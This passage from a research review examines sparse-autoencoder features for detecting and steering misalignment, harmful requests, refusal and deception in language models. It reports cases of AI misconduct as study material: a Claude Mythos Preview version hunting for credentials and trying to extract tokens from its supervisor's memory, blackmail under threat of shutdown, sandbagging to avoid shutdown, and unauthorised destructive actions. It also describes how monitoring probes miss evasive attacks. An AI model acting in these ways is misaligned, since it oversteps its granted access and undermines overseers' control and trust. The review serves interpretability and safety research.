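where the $\theta_j$ are the angles between the spaces they span. It is 1 for identical spaces and about 0.0016 for two random sets of eight in this model. The persona set had an overlap of 0.182 with the style set and 0.097 with the topic set, so about 82% of it lay outside style.

Removing persona directions throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

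This is good evidence that, in at least one model, the features represent something other than style. It doesn't show whether they represent a trait or a character, because "reckless" could describe either. The answer probably also differs between features. Gemma's jailbreak persona looks like a character, and the sarcasm features look like a manner of speaking. Llama's feature for abusive control activates on text about that subject, but produces a trait when turned up.

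### Power-seeking

No published study appears to have directly tested a dictionary feature for power-seeking, which would mean turning the feature up or down and measuring whether the model tries to gain or keep more power than its task requires. The evidence for Claude's treacherous-turn and biding-time features still consists only of labels and sample texts.

The persona studies offer some evidence on power-seeking because their steered models often generate text about power. Vetter and colleagues write that most of the features that caused misalignment involve the pursuit of power and control. With the megalomania feature turned up, Gemma 2 generated "One world, one people, all worshipping me". But the test questions encourage such answers, for example by asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. Wang and colleagues classify 11.4% of their prompts as power-seeking, but their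 grader counts a wish for power in reply to a leading question as misaligned only if it involves harm. A high misalignment score is therefore weak evidence of power-seeking in particular.

Power-seeking could also go undetected. An AI agent that quietly collected passwords and permissions it didn't need, while remaining polite and breaking no law, might score zero for misalignment. A feature for megalomaniacal declarations might well stay inactive, because the agent wouldn't make any.

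The closest behavioural evidence on power-seeking comes from features with other labels. In GPT-4o, the feature for descriptions of crimes was the most effective at making the model remove safety oversight. In Anthropic's work on Claude, turning up a feature related to desperation led to blackmail when the model faced a shutdown. A developer who monitored only features whose labels mention power would have missed both of these features.

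## Features for dangerous content and harmful requests

A feature that responds to a topic may work well for detecting dangerous material, even though it is a poor detector of the model's own lies. If a feature accurately labelled "biological weapons" fires, the text is about biological weapons, whoever wrote it.

The subject of a text doesn't show whether someone is discussing a danger, asking for help with it or giving that help. In computer security, a student may ask how a famous data breach happened, while a criminal asks for help breaking into a company's network. The model may then help the criminal or refuse. All of these texts use much the same vocabulary. Judging by their published examples, Claude's features for biological weapons and scam emails respond to the subject.

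### Harmful intent in Gemma

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionary features from layer 20 of the assistant version of Gemma 2 9B could detect requests for harmful help. A prompt counted as harmful even if the model complied, so the features had to detect the user's intent rather than the model's refusal.

The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts, drawn from a set of harmful requests and a set of ordinary instructions. It tested them on 1,014 more of the same kind and on 3,850 prompts from other collections. Some harmful requests were disguised, and the prompts from other collections used disguises that were not in the training data. The team also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. Such a prompt keeps all the dangerous vocabulary but asks for no dangerous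 help, so a feature that detects only the subject should misclassify it.

| Detector | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC 0.999 |
| Best single feature | Failed to fit even the training data | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 features | Near perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.0018 below the ordinary probe | 0.048 below the ordinary probe |

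Further training of the dictionary on chats helped, but closed only about half the gap.

The researchers had expected features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less room to pick up accidental differences between the two training sets. They offer several explanations for why the features didn't do better. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may have missed some of the concepts or learned them badly. The dictionary may also contain features for the accidental differences that are just as clean as the relevant ones. The last row of the table supports the idea that the dictionary is missing something, since even all the features together had lost information that the ordinary probe could use.

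Features helped the team clean its data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best early on, because only the harmless training set contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences, so the dictionary may have contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws with simpler methods too.

Because of this study and other negative findings, the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and turned to other topics, including how training changes a model and how models trained to deceive work internally. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour but suspected that the field had put too much effort into them.

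### Passages that contain violence or harassment

A month later, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, reported a better result for features. They tried to detect violence and harassment from GPT-4o's activations on 2,610 passages that experts at OpenAI had labelled for restricted content. These labels describe what a passage contains, which is closer to a subject than to an intention.

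The classifier was trained on each feature's highest activation anywhere in the passage, using only the 1,000 features that differed most between positive and negative examples. It beat a linear probe that read the activations at the last token. With plenty of training data, as few as ten features were competitive for harassment. But the advantage didn't always carry over to another language or format. In two of four tests, the feature-based classifier did worse on unfamiliar data than a linear probe with the same accuracy on familiar data.

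*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that positive and negative results like these need not contradict each other, because the studies combine tokens differently and use different baselines. Both differences matter here. The DeepMind team suspects that Gemma gathers information about harmful intent at the marker that ends the user's turn, so searching the whole prompt for a peak adds little, but a violent sentence can occur anywhere in a long passage. Tillman and Mossing's baseline also used only one token. According to the survey, features lost some of their advantage in Kantamneni's study once the linear probe could weigh all the tokens.

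*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) suggests one reason a detector built on features might fail on unfamiliar prompts. The same request can activate different features when someone adds an irrelevant sentence or changes the format. In all 27 dictionaries studied, changing the context or format shifted the features more than small edits to wording or punctuation did.

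They then trained linear classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from the features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$ in the classifier and its activation changes by $\delta_i$, the classifier's score changes by

$$\Delta z = \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

In a hypothetical case, a harmful prompt scores 1.0 above the alarm threshold. A new format lowers one feature's activation by 2 and another's by 1. Their weights are 0.4 and 0.5, so the score falls by 1.3 and the classifier misses the prompt. A third feature has a weight of 3 but doesn't change the score if its activation stays the same, so a developer who inspected only the features with the largest weights would overlook the problem.

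In Gemma, the features that Mei and Ma selected for large, consistent shifts changed the score by 0.240 on average, compared with 0.022 for features with matching weights. Some difference is to be expected from this selection. More usefully, information about these shifts improved predictions of which prompts the classifier would repeatedly get wrong, raising the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.935.

### From Gemma to Gemini

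Linear probes have trouble with unfamiliar prompts too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes DeepMind's later work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash without a dictionary. The harmless test prompts included questions about past security incidents and requests to check code for weaknesses, which share much vocabulary with real attacks.

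The table compares three probes, all trained without any very long prompts. Those in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Peak of a running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
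| Peak of a weighted average over ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 11.48% |

Averaging token scores fails because a long prompt dilutes the signal. If 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and 980 harmless tokens score −1 each, the average is −0.88, which looks harmless. Looking for a peak in the scores solves that problem, but the simple version of this method flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations. It reacted to almost any talk of attacks, so it was again responding to the subject of a conversation rather than to whether it was harmful.

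The third probe, which also has a more complex design than the other two, was a reasonable compromise. Kramár and colleagues then used a language model for the roughly 8% of cases where this probe was uncertain. The combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes informed by this work into production versions of Gemini. These probes still miss many attacks designed to evade them.

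### Removing hazardous biology knowledge

A developer might also want to stop the model from using dangerous knowledge at all. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to do this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* by clamping biology features in two small Gemma models. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge. Because a model can get about a quarter of these right by guessing, they kept only the questions it answered correctly with the options in all 24 possible orders. This left 172 questions for Gemma 2B, the older model.

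They first studied a feature that fires on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. On one question about antibiotic resistance, setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer with more than 99% probability. Setting it to about −20 made the model give one particular wrong answer, also with more than 99% probability. This seems more like pushing the model towards a different belief than making it forget, since forgetting should lead to guessing. Because the feature's subject is harmless, suppressing it could also affect answers about ordinary biology.

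The team then looked for features that fired often on papers related to biological weapons and rarely on Wikipedia text, and clamped 10, 20 or 50 of them at once. In Gemma 2 2B, this could suppress about as much knowledge as a fine-tuning method called RMU, but it did more harm to the model's answers on unrelated exam questions. The knowledge also stayed in the model's weights, so anyone with access to them could switch off the clamp and recover it.

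A control experiment tested whether the features' own directions mattered. Whenever one of the chosen features fired, the program pushed the activations along a random feature's direction instead. This was much less effective in Gemma 2 2B, but it worked just as well in the older Gemma 2B. In the older model, the features may therefore have served mainly to detect biology, and almost any strong push may have been enough to spoil the answer.

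Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, made detection a separate step. For a prompt $x$ of $T$ tokens, they calculated the share of tokens on which at least one of the selected features $S$ fires:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) > 0 \text{ for some } i \in S\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The program clamped all the selected features to a large negative value at every token, but only if $\rho(x)$ was higher than for 95% of ordinary Wikipedia texts, so a single stray word didn't trigger the clamp.

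The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B on questions that the original model always answered correctly. Each method's results use the settings that removed the most hazardous knowledge while keeping about 99% accuracy on the unrelated exam.

| Method | Hazardous biology questions still correct | Unrelated exam questions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping whenever a feature fires | 59.22% | 99.03% |
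| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% |
| Clamping only when the whole prompt looks hazardous | 29.64% | 99.34% |

The last method brought the model close to guessing. However, the unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so a clamp that also impaired the model's answers to harmless virology questions would have scored just as well. The figures therefore don't show that the method separates dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

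This sort of result may not require a dictionary. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) steered the activations of a different model, Zephyr 7B, away from hazardous cybersecurity material. Accuracy fell from 43.10% to 26.47% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, but only from 58.90% to 58.05% on the general exam MMLU.

### Turning refusal up

A developer can also try to make the model refuse harmful requests more often, instead of removing knowledge. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a feature that would do this in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. They found 52 features that fired on at least two tokens of a single refusal, and clamped each one on a sample of 250 prompts. Clamping feature 22373 increased refusals of unsafe prompts the most.

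They compared clamping this feature to using a system prompt that told the model to be responsible and to refuse persistent attempts to get around its safety rules.

| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.33% | 69.50% | 90.65% | 96.02% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.03% | 18.10% | 40.63% | 68.36% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.92% | 29.36% | 42.74% | 32.58% |
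| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.80% | 68.00% | 58.62% | 35.98% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.50% | 83.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% |

At the higher setting, the model refused two thirds of the safe prompts. It also lost more than half of its accuracy in mathematics. It gave wrong answers to exam questions, but O'Brien and colleagues found no case where it refused one. On multiple-choice questions, it picked option C far too often.

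Refusal itself doesn't seem to cause the drop in exam scores, because amplifying a feature for Western philosophy instead could lower them even further. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal also lowered its scores, which suggests that strong clamping damages models more generally.

The results depended heavily on the choice of feature. Clamping feature 20528, the runner-up in the search, to 12 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by about 21 percentage points and refusals of safe ones by 13. Clamping feature 22373 to the same value raised them by 38 and 62 points, respectively. With feature 20528 clamped, the mathematics score was still 76.88%. Against one type of automated attack, clamping both features to only 4 cut the success rate from 53.75% to 13.00%, with little effect on the exams.

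O'Brien and colleagues also tried clamping only when a separate classifier flagged a prompt as unsafe. This avoided much of the damage and still raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 27.57 points. But a developer with such a classifier could instead return a standard refusal to every flagged prompt, without steering the model.

Later studies have examined refusal in more detail, but their methods can fail to distinguish recognising a harmful request from refusing it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for features that different categories of refusal share by comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. This comparison would select a feature for harmful requests as readily as a feature for refusing, so only steering can separate the two.

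The measure of success can also hide the side effects of steering. In its steering test on Qwen3, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and treats refusal as the goal for both harmful and harmless requests. A model that refused every request with such a phrase would therefore get a perfect score.

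## What clamping a feature does and does not establish

In Phi-3 Mini, a strong clamp on one feature raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 96%. It also cut the model's score in school mathematics by more than half. Anyone who saw only the refusals could conclude that the feature represents refusal and that the model normally refuses because of it. Many claims about deception, flattery and malice features depend on the same argument, which has five premises:

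1. When researchers clamp the feature to a high value, the model shows the behaviour named in the label.
2. The feature's own direction causes this, and an equally large push in another direction would not.
3. At the lower values that the feature reaches without a clamp, it has the same effect, only weaker.
4. The model relies on the feature when it shows the behaviour without steering.
5. The clamp changes this behaviour and little else.

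A steered transcript is evidence that the clamped feature can cause a behavior such as deception, but not that the feature causes that behavior when the model runs without steering.

### Five claims and their tests

The conclusion combines several claims, and each needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The direction can produce the behaviour | Dose curve, with random features at the same strengths | The behaviour becomes more common as strength rises, the text stays coherent, and random features do much less |
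| The behaviour needs the feature | Ablation on prompts that normally produce the behaviour | The behaviour becomes rarer, and ablating random features doesn't have this effect |
| The feature carries the behaviour on ordinary inputs | Restoring natural values, by giving the feature the activation it has on a matched prompt | The behaviour changes along with the activation |
| The effect is specific | Side-effect tests on unrelated tasks and similar behaviours | Little else changes |
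| The label is right | New texts and tasks on which the label and its rivals predict different results | The label predicts them better |

A feature can pass one test and fail another. Turning up Gemma 3's jailbreak persona feature made most answers malicious, but turning it down only partly repaired a model that had become malicious through bad legal advice. Clamping the features for being addressed changed how sycophantic Gemma was, although their labels don't mention sycophancy. Most of the deception features tried on Llama in the secret-role games failed the first test.

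### Why large clamps leave the normal range

In most of their demonstrations, Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature to between 2 and 20 times the highest activation they had observed in ordinary text.

A short calculation shows what this does to the activations. Suppose the residual stream vector at some token has length 100, and the feature is inactive there. Its direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to the vector, and its highest observed activation is 10. Clamping it to $k$ times the maximum adds $10k$ along that direction, so the new length and the angle between the old and new vectors are

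$$\sqrt{100^2 + (10k)^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta = \arctan\frac{10k}{100}$$

| Clamp | New length | Angle | Original content after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × maximum | 100.5 | 6° | 99.5% |
| 5 × maximum | 111.8 | 27° | 89% |
| 10 × maximum | 141.4 | 45° | 71% |
| 20 × maximum | 223.6 | 63° | 45% |

The last column matters because many models rescale this vector to a standard length before each layer uses it. When the feature is clamped at 20 times its maximum, rescaling leaves everything the model had computed about the conversation at less than half its usual strength. The clamp also applies at every token, whereas the feature might normally fire on three or four words of a reply.

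The lengths are invented, but real interventions can be this large. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) measured a strong push along one feature in Qwen3 1.7B. The push made the vectors about 1.5 times as long and turned them about 50 degrees from the originals (a cosine similarity of 0.64).

Clamping a feature far above its natural maximum gives the later layers activation vectors unlike those in training, so the output may reflect how they handle unfamiliar input. Results from large clamps can still be informative if the experiment tests several strengths. If a behaviour becomes steadily more common as the clamp rises from the feature's natural values to 5 times the maximum, the result at the top of the range is probably a stronger version of the feature's normal effect.

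### When turning a feature up removes the behaviour

A feature's effect sometimes changes unevenly as steering strength increases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature whose top-activating texts are disclaimers in which an AI says that it is only an AI. Without steering, Qwen gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At the highest steering strength tested, it never did. At half that strength, it answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. In Gemma 2 2B, turning a similar feature *down* replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent.

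Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that a label based on top-activating texts may describe a direction only over part of its range. But a bent curve can also be a sign of damage: another Qwen feature, labelled for metaphysical questions, produced a similar curve because the text had become incoherent. Some answers passed the usual automatic checks for loops and abnormal length even though their vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. A search through 50 Qwen features found no other coherent change of voice, because pushes strong enough to change the style had already degraded the text.

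The most striking bent curve comes from a much larger model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, only to selected partners. Its *System Card* (2026) describes an incident with an earlier version of the model. A user asked it to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it didn't have the credentials to sign it. When it said so, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract tokens from the memory of the program supervising it.

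A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired on and off throughout the transcript and peaked when the model suggested tools that can copy a running program's memory. Anthropic's researchers had the model continue the transcript many times with the feature turned up or down by various amounts.

- With the feature turned down, the model didn't consider searching the supervisor's memory. It carried on with the task by ordinary means and rarely refused.
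- With the feature turned up moderately, the model searched for credentials less often because it refused more. It would stop, describe the task as unsafe and decline to continue.

The search became rarer whether the feature was turned up or down. A researcher who only turned it up would conclude that the feature prevents credential theft, and only turning it down would lead to the opposite conclusion, that the feature causes the theft. Measuring refusals separately showed that the two changes worked differently. The model's text was still coherent at these strengths, so a general breakdown in its output doesn't explain the result.

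In some other scenarios, a moderate increase made the misaligned action more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. Anthropic infers that such features encode both the content of a forbidden action and a negative connotation. On this account, a small increase makes the idea more prominent, so the model is more likely to act on it, while a large increase strengthens the connotation enough to trigger guilt or refusal, which overrides the action.

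As supporting evidence, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with directions it had built for emotions. The ten most similar were all negative and intense. The closest were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13. That is low, equivalent to an angle of about 83 degrees, but higher than chance would produce. Two random directions in a space with 8,192 dimensions, like that of Llama 3.3 70B, typically have a similarity of about 0.01.

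The double role is plausible, but the data are limited. Anthropic describes the pattern as recurring but charts only this transcript and doesn't show the curves that rise before they fall. Writing about unsafe code is also full of warnings, so steering the model strongly towards the subject might make it write a warning without anything like guilt being involved. Suppressing guilt-related features during the same steering would help to decide between these explanations.

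The result also shows that a developer can't tell from a dangerous-sounding label whether to turn a feature up or down. Turning this feature down would have stopped the credential search, but might also have removed the refusals it can trigger. Claude 3 Sonnet's general harm feature, which contributed to refusing a drug request, raises the same concern.

### Random features and the sandbagging test

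*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* shows how large an effect an unrelated feature can seem to have. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B that it would be shut down if it seemed too capable, and its accuracy on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 58.6% to 15.6%.

They then steered the model with 15 features from Goodfire's dictionary, each at four strengths. Five features concerned sandbagging, deception or testing, five concerned expertise, accuracy or following instructions, and five were unrelated. The researchers measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

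$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6\%}{58.6\% - 15.6\%}$$

The accuracies in the table follow from this formula.

| Intervention | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for word problems about random selection, turned down | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| Feature for intentionally misrepresenting one's true capability, turned down | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| Feature for Japanese emoticons, turned up | 21.8% | 25.0% |
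| Telling the model that this is not a test | 83.3% | 51.4% |

An unrelated feature produced the best result, and the feature that sounds most like sandbagging came close behind. The researchers thought the relevant features did slightly better overall than the unrelated ones, but they called the results mixed.

The accuracies suggest a simpler explanation, that steering moved the model towards random guessing. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, which counts as a recovery of 21.9%. The highest accuracy with steering, from 60 combinations of feature and strength, was 26.9%, which is within the margin of error of guessing on about 1,000 questions. To score only 15.6% without steering, the model had to use its knowledge to avoid the right answers. Any steering that disrupted this effort would raise its accuracy towards 25% without bringing back hidden knowledge. The researchers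 also suggest that steering might only be adding noise.

Researchers can measure this kind of effect by repeating the steering with random features, as Lim and colleagues did in their study of transcoders. They drew random groups the same size as the group they were testing, excluding the target features, and steered and scored each group in the same way. The results show how large an effect can be by chance. If the chosen group had no special role, for example, it would have only a 1% chance of beating all of 99 random groups.

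A random direction isn't a neutral intervention, though. The ones Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested reduced the model's normal variety of vocabulary by about a third. A deception direction therefore has to do clearly better than random ones. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* found a large difference between them, although the small number of scenarios left wide margins of error.

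For the comparison, both interventions must also move the activations by the same distance. Clamping each feature to 5 times its own maximum can move them by very different distances, because one feature may normally fire much more strongly than the other. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen instead matched the length and angle of the steered vectors before comparing the resulting outputs.

### Removing a feature

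Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs a feature, but it can miss a feature's role when other features compensate for its loss. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features, for the philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three at once, some answers were grammatical but had placeholders instead of ingredients and tools. A strict check found this in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they steered the model equally strongly in random directions.

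Those labels are unrelated to soup or tyres. Each feature would have seemed safe to suppress if tested alone for side effects, but a developer who then turned off several "bad" features together might have seriously damaged the model.

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports a similar gap between one feature and many. One feature helped distinguish things the model knew about from things it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering it did not change how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. Ablating 200 features had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than ablating random sets of 200. But according to the paper's title, this effect was to cause hallucinations, not to improve the model's judgement of when to refuse. Researchers can therefore use a random-feature control to confirm that an effect is real and still be wrong about what the effect is.

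Ablation also doesn't show whether a behaviour would stay away. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, a very small model with 82 million parameters, by repeating these steps ten times:

1. Run the model on 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements written by GPT-4. Score each feature by dividing its highest activation on the false statements by its average activation on the true ones.
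2. Remove up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, stopping earlier if the damage to the model exceeds a limit.
3. Fine-tune the model for five rounds on false statements only.
4. Calculate the deception score again.

The score fell sharply after each removal, then returned to its old level or higher within a few rounds of fine-tuning. Over the ten cycles, the model's general language ability declined. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and entangled with other abilities.

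The experiment suggests a narrower conclusion, that a developer shouldn't expect removing a feature to protect a model against later training. Fine-tuning on false statements teaches a model to produce them, so the behaviour could return even if the ablation had removed it completely. The deception score also measures how features respond to false statements, not how often the model says something false. Most of the rise in perplexity happened during fine-tuning, and such narrow training could harm the model with or without ablation. Kapelko acknowledges that ablating random features would have made the evidence stronger.

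An early attempt in the same project failed. Kapelko kept the same numbered features switched off throughout, and perplexity rose to 120 after the first period of fine-tuning. The training had changed the model's activations so much that the old dictionary no longer described them.

### Testing features at their natural values

Researchers can test whether a feature contributes to a behaviour on ordinary inputs by keeping the feature's activation within its normal range. They need two versions of a prompt, one that often produces the behaviour and one that rarely does. They run the first version with the feature set to the activation it has on the second, and change nothing else.

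Suppose an assistant lies about a missed deadline in 60% of runs when its manager is threatening to replace it, and in 10% when the manager is friendly. If resetting one feature to its values from the friendly version lowers the first rate to 50%, the feature's share of the difference is

$$\frac{60\% - 50\%}{60\% - 10\%} = 20\%$$

The rest of the effect would have to come from elsewhere. Researchers should also run the reverse test, adding the feature's values from the threatening version to the friendly one. No published work on deception features seems to include a complete test of this kind, so the claim that such features mediate lies in normal use has the least support of the five.

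Anthropic tested steering with directions for emotions, which aren't dictionary features. The researchers collected real coding sessions in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session just before the destructive action and had the model continue. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" reduced deliberation and made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect.

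In unsteered sessions, directions for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought, and directions for negative emotions were less active. This matches the steering results. The two findings together are better evidence than either alone, although an easy-looking task might cause both high "relaxed" activations and hasty actions. Swapping in naturally occurring activation values would help rule that out.

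Even a feature that passes all these tests may pass them in only one version of a model. Anthropic found that individual features' effects often changed during the later stages of Mythos Preview's training. It found no clear correlation between the effect of steering a feature and how much the feature's activation had changed over that training.

### Side effects

Clamping a feature may prevent a harmful action by damaging the model's general abilities. In *selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in gemma 3*, steering a murder-related feature in Gemma 3 27B could not bring the murder rate in the test close enough to zero without many responses breaking down. Steering features for recognising a test didn't have this problem, so the damage depended on the feature as well as the model.

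General capability tests catch only some side effects of clamping. If a developer turned down a deception feature, the model might still do well in mathematics but refuse to write a villain's lines, miss a phishing email or reveal a password it should keep secret. These tasks all involve deception without the model misleading its user. Suppressing a feature specific to the model's own lying should not affect them, but suppressing one that represents deception as a subject probably would.

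### What the label "deception" licenses

The interpretation of Berg and colleagues' result depends almost entirely on the feature labels. After the prompt about focusing on its own focus, Llama 3.3 70B claimed to be conscious far more often with features labeled as deception and role-play turned down than with them turned up. If the labels are right, reducing deception led to more claims of experience, which would make the model's usual denials look like lies. Berg and colleagues write that, taken at face value, the result implies that models may be role-playing their denials.

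The experiment gives stronger evidence than most that the features can produce the effect. Six features, tested one at a time at strengths from −0.6 to +0.6, all shifted the answers in the same direction. The effect also depended on the opening prompt. When the model had first written about Roman history or about consciousness as a concept, or had received no opening prompt, it never claimed to have experiences, whichever way the researchers steered, so a general tendency to answer "yes" can't explain the result.

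Berg and colleagues also tested whether turning the features down simply weakened the rules learned in safety training. Turning them down didn't make answers to violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts noticeably worse. But answers to toxic prompts scored 1.00 out of 5 for toxicity with the features turned down and 2.05 with them turned up, and political bias rose from 1.35 to 1.90. The researchers see no general effect. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the difference in toxicity suggests that the features may affect more than honesty.

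They report no control with random features. They also don't report whether the deception features are active when unsteered Llama denies being conscious. One would expect those features to be active if the denial were a lie.

The published answers fit a subject feature quite well. With the features turned up, Llama called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and described its words as a fabrication. If steering makes deception the topic of an answer about consciousness, the model would probably write that the consciousness is fake. It would then deny being conscious more often, but this would not show whether its denials are honest.

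Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on activations from questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. Some prompts forced the model to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth, so that a classifier could learn to separate the true answer from the model's output. When they asked Llama 3.1 70B about its own consciousness, it gave "yes" an average probability of 0.23, and their most reliable classifier gave 0.21. For the same questions about humans, the figures were 0.96 and 0.98. They found no clear sign that the model's denials were untruthful.

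They suggest two ways to reconcile this with the steering result. The "deception" features might track compliance with what the model learned in its later training, so turning them down would change what the model believes instead of stopping a lie. Or the prompt about focusing on focus might create a state the model doesn't otherwise have. Kaiser and Enderby can't rule this out because they didn't use that prompt and studied a slightly different Llama.

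Kaiser and Enderby's classifiers need the same scrutiny as the features. A classifier trained on facts about people and computers might reflect what people usually write about language models, regardless of what the model believes about itself. In Qwen3 32B, two of the three classifiers largely followed the model's output when a prompt forced it to say "yes", and Kaiser and Enderby consider those two less reliable.

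The denials may be stock phrasing learned in training, rather than lies or honest reports. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, searched the training data of two families of open models for statements about being conscious. The standard denial was almost absent from the general text the models first learned from, but common in the small set of example dialogues later used to train them as assistants. When Šekrst removed the chat format, most of the trained self-description disappeared. Turning down a role-play feature might likewise weaken the assistant's standard phrasing, including the denials. The models Šekrst studied have at most 1.4 billion parameters, so this explanation may not apply to Llama 70B.

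Šekrst applies the same standard to "yes" and "no", since neither is better evidence than the other if the model was trained to say it. The steering result shows that these features affect Llama's answer after one kind of prompt. But assuming that suppressing them makes the model answer truthfully requires their label to be right, which the experiment doesn't establish.

### Whether features steer better than simpler methods

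A developer who only wants to change a model's behaviour may not care what a feature represents, as long as clamping it works better than the alternatives. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs and that prompting was much more effective than the other methods.

The benchmark gives a model ordinary instructions while steering it towards a concept such as baseball. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction, and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero for any of them makes the overall score zero, as when clamping produces an answer full of baseball that doesn't follow the instruction.

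In their partial rebuttal of May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this comparison underrated SAEs for two reasons. The benchmark relied on machine-written labels from Neuronpedia, so a good feature with a bad label would look like a failure. It also used one steering strength for every feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept up to 50 of the best feature-tag pairs for each forum, and chose a separate strength for each pair. With tags from several forums, features then scored about as well as LoRA did in the original study, but still below prompting. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is a hard baseline to match because developers train assistant models to follow instructions.

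Removing the selection method's filter for features with a strong effect on the output made little difference. The features that matched human tags best therefore tended to steer well too, which is some evidence that careful labels can predict causal effects.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. AxBench is closer to the situation of a developer who picks a feature by its existing label. The rebuttal shows what the best-matched features can do after a search that could drop any concept without a good feature. Someone who needs to control deception can't drop that concept if the search finds no good feature for it.

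Both studies also give a model credit for including a topic in its text, something a subject feature should be good at causing. Neither tests whether steering makes a model more honest. The sandbagging experiment is closer to a safety problem. In that experiment, adding a short reassurance to the prompt recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, compared with 26% for the best feature. The researchers don't expect the reassurance to work on a model that sandbags competently, since such a model could ignore it.

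Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and think this makes it less useful in production. They consider it more useful for research, because a successful intervention can show that a feature's label doesn't just reflect a coincidence in the texts someone used to write it.

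## Features compared with linear probes as detectors

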